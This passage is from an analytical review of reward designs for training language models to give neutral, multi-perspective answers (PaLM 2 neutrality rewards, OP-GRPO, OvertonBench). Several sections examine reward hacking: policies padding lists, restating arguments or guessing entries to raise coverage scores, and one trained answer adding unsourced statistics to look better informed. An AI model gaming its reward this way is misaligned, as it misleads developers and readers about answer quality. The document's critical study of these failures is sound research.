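The instruction matters too. Without it, PaLM 2 was neutral on 39.7% of the training-topic questions, and the best method was neutral on 93.6%. The instruction defines neutrality in the same words as the judge's prompt, which may have helped every model that received the instruction.

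Three of the ten templates ask for arguments on one side only. When a user who endorsed factory farming asked for arguments in its favour, PaLM 2 listed four, while the best model described both sides. The judge counts an answer as neutral only if it covers all significant views, so a model that followed these one-sided requests would fail about 30% of the test. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from overriding what users asked for, which some of them would consider a fault.

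### How far to trust the judges

The judge model for neutrality matched the human labels on 95% of the 300 rated answers, compared with 91% for the average annotator. It also differs from the reward model, so the policy did not train directly on its labels. But its 5% error rate is larger than the two-point gain in neutrality from reinforcement learning. Although the gain is statistically significant, the confidence intervals reflect variation between answers, not systematic errors by the judge. People wrote all 300 answers used to check the judge, and trained models may make different mistakes.

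The judges of depth were checked less rigorously. Among the neutral answers in the dataset, those with higher human scores more often had supportive details and less often oversimplified. This makes the two measures reasonable proxies for quality, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not compare the judges' labels with human labels for the same features. Agreement between a model judge and people can vary widely by task. In a comparison by Sidahmed and colleagues on 50 samples, a PaLM 2 judge agreed with people on 90.7% of harmlessness verdicts but only 77.2% of judgments about summaries.

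The only people who assessed the trained models' answers were the researchers, who read examples, including answers to five randomly chosen questions.

### The reward failed without fine-tuning first

Reinforcement learning that started from the original PaLM 2 produced less neutral answers than picking the best of ten samples, although both methods used the same reward model. Without the instruction, PaLM 2 was neutral 39.7% of the time on the training topics. Reinforcement learning raised this to 48.5% and best-of-10 to 53.7%, while fine-tuning an adapter reached 91.8%. According to the March version, these policies "do not work if not initialized", but neither version gives a reason.

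One possible explanation, suggested by the best-of-10 figure, is that PaLM 2 is reliably neutral on some questions and almost never on others. If it had a 40% chance of writing a neutral answer to every question, ten samples would include at least one 99.4% of the time, and an accurate reward model would usually pick it. The actual rate was 53.7%. PaLM 2 could produce that result if, for example, it always answered 39.7% of the questions neutrally and had a 2.6% chance per sample on the rest. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy samples, and on those harder questions a neutral one would appear about once in 38 attempts. Fine-tuning makes neutral answers common, so the reward can select for quality among them.

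The drift penalty is less likely to be the main cause. At the optimum, with β at 0.1 in the objective above, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(0.9/0.1), or about 8,100, which would raise a 2.6% chance to 99.5%. The policy stopped far short of that optimum, unless the penalty was much stronger or the reward gap much smaller.

The policy may also have hacked the reward by finding answers that the reward model scored highly but the judge did not rate as neutral. Hoffmann and colleagues do not report the final policy's reward, which would help to distinguish the explanations. A low reward would suggest a shortage of good samples, while a high one would suggest a flaw in the reward model.

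### One score for the whole answer

The reward model gives each answer a single score. Unlike the reward in the next section, it doesn't count perspectives, and a developer can't tell from the score which perspective is missing. If a draft on the drinking age ignored road deaths, a colleague could point that out, but the reward model could only give the draft a lower score, and only if it had been trained to reward such arguments. The 99% neutrality rate is therefore compatible with answers that cover two of six perspectives. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how to source perspectives.

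The reward discourages long lists only indirectly. It had no explicit length penalty, but the highly rated examples and the fine-tuning targets were all short. The writers kept their answers to one or two paragraphs because readers prefer short ones, and accepted that these would not be exhaustive. PaLM 2 wrote five arguments about online anonymity under bold headings, all on one side, whereas the best model covered both sides in a single paragraph. This brevity also limits how many perspectives an answer can explain.

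Measuring details and oversimplification tests depth better than counting mentions, because a bare label contains no supporting fact. But a detail can inform readers about a topic without explaining why people disagree about it. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate their method with two answers on gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. The model with only a fine-tuned adapter explained that opponents think the practice undermines democracy and can leave minorities unrepresented. After reinforcement learning, the model reduced the opposing case to the claim that gerrymandering is "a form of voter suppression" and used the space for legal facts.

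At least one of those facts is wrong. The answer claims that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering "is not unconstitutional", but the Court actually held that such claims raise political questions beyond the reach of the federal courts, according to a summary of *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) on Justia, a legal information site. The answer's next claim, that states can pass laws against the practice, is closer to the decision, which Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, describes as leaving the matter to Congress and the state legislatures. The answer also says that 18 states had such laws in 2023, but it names none of them and cites no source, so a reader could not easily check the number. Reinforcement learning did not introduce the error about the Court, since the fine-tuned model had made a similar one, but it added a date and a statistic that made the answer look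 better informed.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not test factual accuracy. They observed that the trained models hallucinate, or present invented information as fact, and doubted that such a small dataset could do much about it. The writers had backed every supportive detail in the training answers with reliable sources, but the reward model scores only a question and an answer, so it cannot check a new claim against a source. It can score a false statistic as highly as a true one if the false one resembles the details in highly rated answers. The share of answers with supportive details rose from 58.3% to 84.9%, but some of those details may be invented.

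## OP-GRPO: a reward for matching a list of reference perspectives

Software can also compute a reward by counting how many reference perspectives an answer contains, using a list the designer supplies for each question. Fu and colleagues' version, OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization), trains the policy with GRPO and this kind of reward. Because the reward is rule-based, a developer can look up which perspectives an answer missed.

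The policy writes a list of core perspectives, followed by a prose summary for the reader. Each perspective names a value and explains how it bears on the question ("In the perspective of Personal freedom, ..."). The software takes the perspectives it scores from the list, so an answer gets full credit for covering a listed perspective even if the summary leaves it out.

Fu and colleagues first train the policy to use this layout by supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 examples. They then apply reinforcement learning on 12,000 prompts, each with its own list of reference perspectives.

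### Where the references come from

The references come from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). It connects 31,000 short situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, to about 218,000 values, rights and duties. People submitted the situations to the online demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system for moral judgments. GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties and explained how each one bears on the situation. For example, honesty counts against telling the lie, while the friend's well-being counts in favour of it.

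Fu and colleagues call these "human reference perspectives", but GPT-4 wrote them and people checked only some of them. (Their paper also gives 218,000 as the number of situations, when it is the number of values, rights and duties.) Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers review a tenth of the dataset, and all three reviewers rated 91% of the entries as good. When asked to add anything GPT-4 had missed, the crowdworkers made a suggestion 0.35% of the time. That is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because thinking of a missing view takes more effort than approving a listed one.

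ValuePrism also records whether each entry supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Fu and colleagues' template keeps the entry's name and explanation but drops this label, so only the wording of the explanation shows whether a reference supports or opposes the action.

Fu and colleagues found at least one repeated point in 16,123 of the 31,028 original lists. GPT-4 had to produce values, rights and duties, so the same objection to theft can appear as a legal right to property and as a moral duty not to steal. An answer would then have to make the same point twice to get full coverage.

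The researchers removed repeated explanations in two stages. A small, fast model first flagged every pair with a similarity above 0.65. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged three times whether the two explanations meant the same thing, and the researchers removed one if at least two of the judgments were yes. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, Qwen3-14B matched the human label 90.5% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4.1, but the researchers chose the smaller Qwen3-14B partly for its speed.

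Fu and colleagues discarded 247 situations that the filter left with only one or two perspectives. Another 794 had three and 2,490 had four, so they used Qwen3-14B to write the 4,078 perspectives needed to bring each up to five. People reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The final dataset has 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each, and the share of lists without repeats rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

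The policy therefore learns to reproduce the perspectives that GPT-4, and occasionally Qwen, generated as relevant to a situation. Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with 683 of the entries and whether any perspective was missing, but these people were responding to GPT-4's lists. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead built their benchmark from participants' own views.

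### Measuring similarity

The software has to decide whether a sentence in the answer expresses the same perspective as a reference, even if the two share few words. It does this with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

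Here u and v are the two embeddings, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The main advantage of comparing embeddings is speed. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. BERT, a language model that had to process the two sentences in each pair together, needed about 50 million computations and 65 hours. Sentence-BERT computes each sentence's embedding once and then compares the embeddings, which took about five seconds.

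Fu and colleagues adapted an embedding model to their task with 15,328 triplets. Each contains a perspective, a second sentence that restates it, and a third that resembles it but makes a different point. Training moves the embeddings of the first two closer together and the embedding of the third away. A sentence can match a reference only if their similarity is at least 0.70. The researchers chose this threshold by testing values from 0.65 to 0.80 in steps of 0.01.

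### Why each sentence may match only one reference

A threshold alone does not prevent double counting. Suppose that three of the references on the drinking age concern road deaths, adulthood and supervised drinking, and that an answer lists these four sentences:

1. "Young drivers crash more often, and alcohol adds to the danger."
2. "A lower limit would put more drunk teenagers on the road."
3. "Anyone old enough to enlist is old enough to buy a beer."
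4. "Bars near the border would earn more from tourists."

The similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | Road deaths | Adulthood | Supervised drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Young drivers | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 2. Drunk teenagers | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 3. Old enough to enlist | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 4. Tourists | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The naive method matches each sentence to its most similar reference and counts every pair with a similarity above 0.70. Sentences 1 and 2 both match road deaths, and sentence 3 matches adulthood. That makes three matches for three references, or 100% coverage, although the answer never mentions supervised drinking. A policy trained on this count could raise its score by repeating the road-safety argument in different words.

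Fu and colleagues instead use what they call mutual-best greedy matching, which allows each sentence and each reference only one partner. The algorithm first discards every similarity below 0.70, which leaves 0.82, 0.91 and 0.86. It takes the largest, 0.91, and pairs sentence 2 with road deaths. It then deletes that sentence's row and that reference's column, which also removes the 0.82. The largest remaining value is 0.86, so the algorithm pairs sentence 3 with adulthood. No values remain, so the answer covers two of the three references.

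The "mutual-best" part of the name refers to a check that each accepted similarity is the highest left in both its row and its column. As written, the algorithm is greedy and always takes the largest value left in the table. That value is necessarily the largest in its row and column, so the check never rejects a pair.

Greedy matching can undercount. Suppose sentence 1 were instead "Teenagers who drink in hiding end up driving home drunk", with a similarity of 0.93 to road deaths and 0.78 to supervised drinking. The algorithm would match it to road deaths and leave sentence 2 unmatched. An algorithm that maximized the number of pairs would cover both perspectives by matching the new sentence to supervised drinking and sentence 2 to road deaths. Still, greedy matching always finds at least half of the maximum number of pairs. Undercounting denies the policy some credit, but for a coverage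 reward this is safer than double counting, which rewards the policy for padding.

### How accurate the matching is

To test the matcher, Fu and colleagues paraphrased reference perspectives by hand and checked whether each method correctly matched the paraphrases to the originals. A method passed a question only if it got every match right. The test included questions with fewer sentences than references and others with more.

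| Method | No more sentences than references | At least as many sentences as references | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as a judge model | 0.945 | 0.600 | 0.816 |
| Embeddings, naive matching | 0.680 | 0.808 | 0.728 |
| Embeddings, one-to-one matching | 0.955 | 0.833 | 0.909 |
| Adapted embeddings, one-to-one matching | 0.990 | 0.867 | 0.944 |

One-to-one matching accounts for most of the improvement over naive matching, and adapting the embeddings adds a further 3.5 points. The final accuracy of 0.944 is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same accuracy results to choose the threshold and another training setting from 112 combinations.

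Qwen3-8B was the best of the four judge models tested. It did about as well as unadapted embeddings on the shorter lists but much worse on the longer ones. It was also slower, taking 1.98 seconds per question against 0.122 for the embeddings. At those rates, one processor would take about 55 hours to get through 100,000 questions with the judge and a little over three hours with the embeddings.

Fu and colleagues conclude that language models are not well suited to this job, but they tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The judges may also have done worse because their instructions were to include perspectives that an answer expressed only "through implied reasoning", while the test counted any extra match as a failure. A larger model with stricter instructions might do better, though it would need more compute.

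The test also used only paraphrases as correct matches, so it measured whether the matcher recognises an idea in new words, but not whether it can do the harder task of telling an argument from its denial. "A limit of 21 keeps drunk teenagers off the roads" and "A limit of 21 does not keep drunk teenagers off the roads" are opposite claims in almost the same words. If their similarity is above 0.70, an answer could get credit for a perspective that it rejects.

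Embedding models are prone to this kind of error. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three of them retrieve arguments for or against a claim. Of the arguments retrieved by the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were on the right topic but the wrong side. Training it on opposing pairs cut this to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, the same training raised the share of retrieved arguments that were on the right side but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

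Sparacino and colleagues did not test OP-GRPO's matcher, and following an instruction to find opposing arguments is a different task from comparing two finished sentences. The triplets may also partly protect OP-GRPO, because the third sentence in each is the closest one that the language model judged to be different. In a list of considerations for and against an action, some of these sentences presumably take the other side. A test with negated references would show how much the triplets help.

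### The three parts of the reward

The matcher supplies the first of two ratios, and a check for repeats supplies the second:

coverage rate = matched references / all references

uniqueness rate = distinct entries / all entries in the answer's list

To count distinct entries, the software groups those that are very similar to one another and counts each group once. Fu and colleagues do not say how similar two entries must be to fall into the same group. The reward is then

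R = R_coverage + R_uniqueness + R_format

R_format is worth up to 0.2 and encourages the two-part layout. The other two terms rise in steps. Coverage is worth up to 1.5:

| Coverage rate | Reward | Matches needed with 5 references | Matches needed with 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.3 | (not possible) | 1 |
| At least 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| At least 0.4 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| At least 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |
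| At least 0.8 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |

The uniqueness reward is 0.3 if every entry is distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, 0.1 if more than 60% are, and 0 otherwise. An answer can earn at most 2.0 points, 1.5 of them for coverage.

Fu and colleagues chose a stepped reward so that small fluctuations in similarity would not keep changing it. But with steps, some matches add nothing. With five references, the first match adds 0.6 points and the next three add 0.3 each, but the fifth adds nothing. With ten, the policy can omit any two and still get the full 1.5. All references count equally, so the reward does not determine which ones the policy omits. The policy is most likely to omit those that are hardest for it to produce, and these could well be the less familiar views.

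The reward does not measure whether an answer represents perspectives fairly. The references are short explanations, so one sentence can match a reference as well as a paragraph could, and no term in the reward compares how well the answer explains the different perspectives.

With these scales, a policy could easily exploit naive matching by repeating one argument. Suppose a question has five references and the policy lists five versions of the road-safety argument. If each version counted as a match, coverage would be 5/5. The answer would lose the whole uniqueness reward but still get 1.5 for coverage and 0.2 for format, a total of 1.7. One-to-one matching allows only one match, so coverage is 1/5 and the total falls to 0.8.

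Fu and colleagues tested one-to-one matching by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with and without it. A separate model estimated how likely each answer was to imply the references, on a scale from 0 to 100. On situations with five references, removing one-to-one matching lowered the average score from 54.6 to 39.4 and the share of answers that averaged above 33 from 88.0% to 56.3%. The untrained model scored 33.2 when prompted to take several perspectives, so without one-to-one matching, training lost more than two thirds of its advantage over prompting. The drop is consistent with the policy earning credit for restating points, but doesn't prove it, because naive matching also makes other mistakes.

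### What extra entries cost

One-to-one matching prevents the policy from getting coverage twice for one perspective. It does not make a long list unprofitable. Take a question on the drinking age with five references: road deaths, brain development, adulthood, supervised drinking and states' rights. Suppose the policy writes three lists, with a sentence of explanation for each entry:

- The short list has four distinct entries. Road deaths, brain development and adulthood match references, and tourism does not.
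- The repetitive list has ten entries. It matches road deaths, brain development, adulthood and supervised drinking, then adds tourism, tax revenue, policing and religion, and finally restates the arguments about roads and adulthood. That makes eight distinct entries.
- The padded list also has ten entries, all of them distinct. It has the same four matches, and its other six entries concern tourism, tax revenue, policing, religion, tradition and the example of other countries.

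| List | References matched | Distinct entries | Coverage | Uniqueness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Repetitive | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Padded | 4 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A further penalty for repeats may reduce the repetitive list's total to 1.6, below the short list's. Either way, the padded list gets the highest possible score. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the short, repetitive and padded lists would have advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34 without the penalty, and −0.39, −0.98 and +1.37 with it. Training would make the short list less likely in both cases.

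Part of the padded list's lead is justified, because it covers supervised drinking and the short list does not. But its six unmatched entries do not lower its score, because the uniqueness term penalises repetition but not irrelevance. Replacing them with six different sentences about gardening would leave the coverage and uniqueness rewards unchanged, since those sentences would also match no reference and repeat nothing.

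This makes guessing worthwhile. The policy writes its answer without access to the references, so any entry it adds is a guess. Suppose it has written the short list and could add six more distinct entries, each with a 10% chance of matching one of the two missing references. The chance of at least one match is 47%. A match raises the coverage reward by 0.3, and the score stays the same if none match, so the six guesses add 0.14 points on average.

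The only risk of adding an entry is that it repeats an old one, and a repeat lowers the reward less when the list is longer. One repeat among five entries reduces the uniqueness reward from 0.3 to 0.1, but one among ten reduces it only to 0.2. OP-GRPO has no length penalty to offset this, only a technical limit of 8,000 tokens per response.

Adding a term for validity to the reward would penalize unmatched entries. Validity is the measure of relevance that Wu and Bodhwani pair with coverage, and it is 3/4 for the short list and 4/10 for the padded one. If the reward added w times the validity, the short list would score higher than the padded one only when w exceeded 0.86, nearly three times the maximum for uniqueness. A smaller weight would reduce the advantage of padding, but the padded list would still score higher.

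A good argument against such a term, at least with these references, is that an unmatched entry may be relevant but missing from GPT-4's list. The example of other countries is a real argument about the drinking age, and a penalty for every unmatched entry would train the policy to avoid it. The policy would then depend even more on the reference list, whereas the present reward at least does not penalize it for mentioning other views.

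Judging relevance separately would avoid this problem. Sorensen and colleagues used the ValuePrism dataset to train Kaleido, a model that can estimate whether a value, right or duty is relevant to a situation. Their system generates 100 candidates, then removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones. People liked its output less overall when the researchers switched off the relevance filter. Ratings didn't drop this way for a version that kept the filter but produced equally long lists, so length alone does not explain the drop. A reward could use a model like Kaleido to penalize the sentences about gardening without penalizing a relevant view that the references lack. The policy would then be training against that model's mistakes as well as the matcher's.

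## What models trained with OP-GRPO learned to write

Training with OP-GRPO more than doubled the coverage scores of small models. Fu and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-8B, rose from 21.0 to 47.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model, scored 39.2 when prompted for multiple perspectives. However, the test and the reward used references from the same dataset. The trained models did less well on a benchmark built from people's own opinions, and their published answers are weaker than their scores would lead a reader to expect.

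### Gains on references from the same dataset

The score comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that an answer implies each reference perspective. Suppose the probabilities for five references on the drinking age are 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.44, so the answer scores 44, although it clearly expresses only two of the five perspectives. Fu and colleagues also report the percentage of answers that average above 0.33, as this one does. On that looser measure, Qwen3-8B reached 78.1% and GPT-5.4 52.4%.

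| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for multiple perspectives | After OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 34.0 | not trained |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 39.2 | not trained |

NLI models are trained to distinguish implication from contradiction, so they are a useful check on a matcher that might match an argument with its denial. The ranking is also fairly robust. On questions with five references, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 with the main NLI model, 43.1 with a second and 71.6 with a third. It beat the untrained model prompted for multiple perspectives each time, and did so again when the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese. But because the scores vary this much with the choice of NLI model, they can't be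 read as the percentage of perspectives covered. The measure also doesn't account for padding, and neither does the reward.

The prompts explain some of the gap. The ordinary prompt asks for one paragraph, which leaves little room for many views. The prompt for multiple perspectives suggests historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, whereas the references are values, rights and duties. GPT-5.4 could therefore follow its instructions well and still miss many references.

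The models had trained on thousands of lists like the ones used to score them. The training data and the 2,000 test questions came from the same dataset, so even if every test situation was new to the models, GPT-4 had written most of the references in both. A high score shows that a model can predict what GPT-4 would list for a situation, which is a narrower skill than representing what people think.

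It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the reward. The main results don't include a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which already taught the policy to write lists of perspectives in the dataset's format. Scores for the summaries kept rising during reinforcement learning, so the reward contributed something.

The two leading models both scored 22% lower on questions with more than ten references than on those with five. Qwen3-8B fell from 57.8 to 44.9 and GPT-5.4 from 44.8 to 35.0. These figures don't support Fu and colleagues' claim that their models decline much more smoothly than the others as the number of references grows.

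GPT-5.4 also rated answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73, compared with 4.58 for GPT-5.4's own answers. The researchers report only the average of the five ratings, so a clear and engaging answer could score well without much depth.

### Longer answers without the uniqueness term

The main evidence that a policy exploited the reward comes from a version without the uniqueness term. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with and without the term and tracked the total number of tokens in the perspective list and the summary. After about step 20, answers kept growing in the run without the term, while their length settled into a stable range in the run with it. The researchers call this growth reward hacking and argue that the model was inflating its answers to raise coverage.

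They also varied the weight of coverage relative to uniqueness:

| Coverage : uniqueness | Coverage score, 5 references | Coverage score, 10 references | Uniqueness, 5 references | Uniqueness, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 (chosen) | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Removing the uniqueness term barely changed the NLI score, so the extra text did not meaningfully improve coverage on an independent measure. This is consistent with the claim of reward hacking, but the uniqueness figures are less consistent with it. If they give the average share of distinct entries in an answer, more than nine in ten entries were still distinct on questions with five references. The drop from 97.7 to 91.4 would lengthen a list with the same number of distinct entries by only about 7%.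 If answers grew much more than that, most of the growth must have come from new entries that matched no reference, or from longer entries and summaries, rather than repetition.

Raising the weight of uniqueness to equal that of coverage lowered the coverage score on questions with five references by almost 11 points and raised uniqueness by only 1.3. A likely reason is that shorter lists are less likely to contain repeats, and a single entry can't contain any. Suppose coverage and uniqueness are each worth up to 1.5 points. A single entry that matches one of five references then earns 0.6 for coverage, 1.5 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format, or 2.3 in total. A list of five that matches four references but includes one repeat earns 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2, or 2.2 in total, so training would favour the single entry. At the chosen 5:1 ratio of coverage to uniqueness, the single entry earns 1.1 and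 the list earns 1.8.

### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO can also lengthen answers by itself. In its original form, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. A token in answer i therefore gets a weight of

A_i / L_i

where A_i is the answer's advantage and L_i is its length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed how this biases training. If two answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.005 in an answer of 200 tokens but only −0.00125 in one of 800. Training discourages the long failure less strongly. Among answers with a positive advantage the bias is reversed, and the short ones get the stronger reinforcement.

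Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The researchers then removed the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO, prevented the runaway growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer ones than a model trained only on correct answers, which supports the idea that weak penalties for long incorrect answers drive the growth.

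OP-GRPO probably has the same bias. Fu and colleagues' objective includes the division by length. They trained with VeRL, which Liu and colleagues list among the software frameworks that divide by length when running PPO, a related algorithm. The continued growth in answer length after step 20 also resembles the growth in the mathematics experiments.

But the bias alone can't explain why the two runs differed, because both presumably used the same algorithm. The uniqueness term must have made the difference. The bias could still have increased length in both runs, with the uniqueness term limiting the increase in one of them.

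The division by the standard deviation helps explain how such a small term could do this. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group ties on the main reward, the secondary rewards determine the advantages. Suppose four answers all earn the full 1.5 points for coverage and 0.2 for format. Three have no repeats and earn 0.3 for uniqueness, and the fourth has one repeat among ten entries and earns 0.2. The totals are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, so a single repeated entry gives the fourth answer an advantage of −1.73, while the others get +0.58. Longer lists are more likely to contain a repeat, so the uniqueness term becomes an indirect penalty on length just when coverage has levelled off, and nothing comparable limits length without it.

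If answers grew because padding gained coverage, the long answers would tend to have positive advantages, and the division by length would slow their growth. If they grew because of the bias from that division, many of the long answers would be failures that training discouraged too weakly. A run with Dr. GRPO and no uniqueness term would help to separate these cases, since any growth that continued there could not come from the division by length. Fu and colleagues don't report such a run. Their experiment shows that the uniqueness term restrained length, but not that the policy had learned to earn coverage by padding.

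### How concise the answers are

Fu and colleagues also present their trained models as concise. The trained Qwen2.5-3B averaged 327 tokens per answer, while GPT-OSS-20B, prompted for multiple perspectives, averaged 897. But for the trained models, they counted only the summary, not the list of perspectives before it. The summary's length is a fair measure of how much someone has to read if the software hides the list, but a poor measure of what the policy learned to write, because the reward for coverage comes entirely from the list.

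In one of the two complete sample answers, the list has about 290 words and the summary about 270. If that ratio were typical, counting both would raise Qwen2.5-3B's average from 327 tokens to about 680, which is about 24% less than GPT-OSS-20B's average instead of 64% less. The prompts also affect length. GPT-OSS-20B was told to analyse the topic "in detail" from six kinds of viewpoint. When the untrained Qwen2.5-3B was asked only for one paragraph, it averaged 162 tokens, half the length of the trained model's summaries.

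### What the sample answers contain

One complete sample responds to the situation "Playing video games instead of working when there's no work to do". The situation has five references, and the answer lists ten perspectives: happiness, productivity, personal growth, work-life balance, autonomy, responsibility, a right to leisure, a right to privacy, a duty to self-care and a duty to contribute. Each reference can match only one perspective, so at least five of the ten did not increase coverage.

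The ten entries make about five distinct arguments, though another reader might group them differently. Those on autonomy, leisure and privacy all defend people's freedom to spend their own time as they like. Those on happiness and self-care both argue for the value of relaxing, and those on productivity, responsibility and the duty to contribute all argue that work should come first. The entries on personal growth and work-life balance each make a separate argument.

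The entry on privacy has a relevant label but adds nothing new to a reader's understanding of the dispute. Privacy could matter here, for example if an employer monitored its workers' screens. But the entry only repeats a point already made under two other labels, that people should be free to play games without interference.

A more serious problem is that none of the three entries against playing games addresses the lack of work to do. According to the summary, the duty to put tasks before leisure applies "especially when there's no immediate need for work", which is backwards. A real objection might be that an employee paid for the hour should ask for another task, but the answer doesn't mention pay, an employer or agreed working hours. Each entry is a single sentence of 22 to 35 words, and some are nearly circular. The productivity entry, for example, is that not working may harm productivity.

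The other complete sample concerns stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. It has 13 entries for a question with ten references. It too includes a right to privacy, here because the theft might expose private information about officials or citizens. It lists both a right to property and a duty not to steal, each with the explanation that it's wrong to take what belongs to someone else. The researchers had filtered the references to remove this kind of repetition. Both samples list values first, then rights, then duties, so the models seem to have learned the original dataset's categories along with its content.

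The reward also helps explain why the summaries read like lists. The format score includes up to 0.05 points for repeating the names of the perspectives in the summary. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the summary explains the perspectives, weighs them against each other or combines those that overlap.

Two complete answers, chosen by Fu and colleagues, can't show how common these faults are. They don't say which of their models wrote the answers. They also don't print the references, so GPT-4's list may itself have included a right to privacy. The samples don't show that the reward caused the faults either, because the policy may have picked up the labels and one-sentence explanations earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the number of irrelevant and overlapping entries before and after reinforcement learning would be better evidence of the reward's effect.

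### A benchmark built from people's own views

A better test of coverage would use perspectives that no language model wrote. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built such a test, OvertonBench, from the human ratings described in the first section. A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it rate an answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Of the 60 questions, 15 are political and 45 concern subjects such as religion, parenting and relationships. Each participant answered three questions and, for each, voted on at least ten statements by other people.

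The algorithm grouped participants using only these votes, not the wording of their answers. The groups were fairly coherent, with people approving of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group, compared with 49% of those from other groups. The models scored 0.35 to 0.41, roughly twice the 0.17 that a model would get by covering exactly one viewpoint per question.

One limit of the method is that some groups are tiny, because about 60 people answered each question and the algorithm often divided them into seven to ten groups. On the question about diversity programmes, the only viewpoint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered was held by about 1.7% of the participants, or one person, who counted for a quarter of the model's score on the question. Results also depend on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the political questions but was significantly below average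 on the others, while DeepSeek V3 showed the opposite pattern.

Still, this is a harder test for OP-GRPO than its own dataset. The NLI score checks whether an answer implies a fixed list of values. Poole-Dayan and colleagues criticise evaluations of this kind because they don't show whether people feel represented.

### A different question for the judge

Fu and colleagues couldn't ask the original participants to rate new answers, so they used the automated version of OvertonBench, in which a judge model predicts each participant's rating. They also changed the judge's prompt, because they believe the original favours answers that take a single side by asking whether the whole answer represents one person's view. Their models write answers with many perspectives, so they told the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's opinion. They present this as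 an adjusted test, not a replacement for the original.

The original participants were asked how far an answer represented their perspective, not whether all of it spoke for them, and a balanced answer can represent a perspective well. The concern is still reasonable, since someone who wants the drinking age to stay at 21 might give a balanced answer a low rating because half of it argues for 18.

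| Model | Prompted for multiple perspectives | After OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.421 | not trained |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | not trained |

All four models improved, so some of what they learned in training carries over to new questions and to views that people wrote themselves. But the gains are smaller than on the original dataset. Compared with prompting for multiple perspectives, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 72% on the dataset's own references and by 10% on this test. Qwen3-8B also lost its lead over GPT-5.4. The gap of 0.013 between them is less than one fully covered question out of 60, which is too small to mean much. Qwen3-8B's eight-point lead on the original test therefore probably depended a lot on its familiarity with that dataset.

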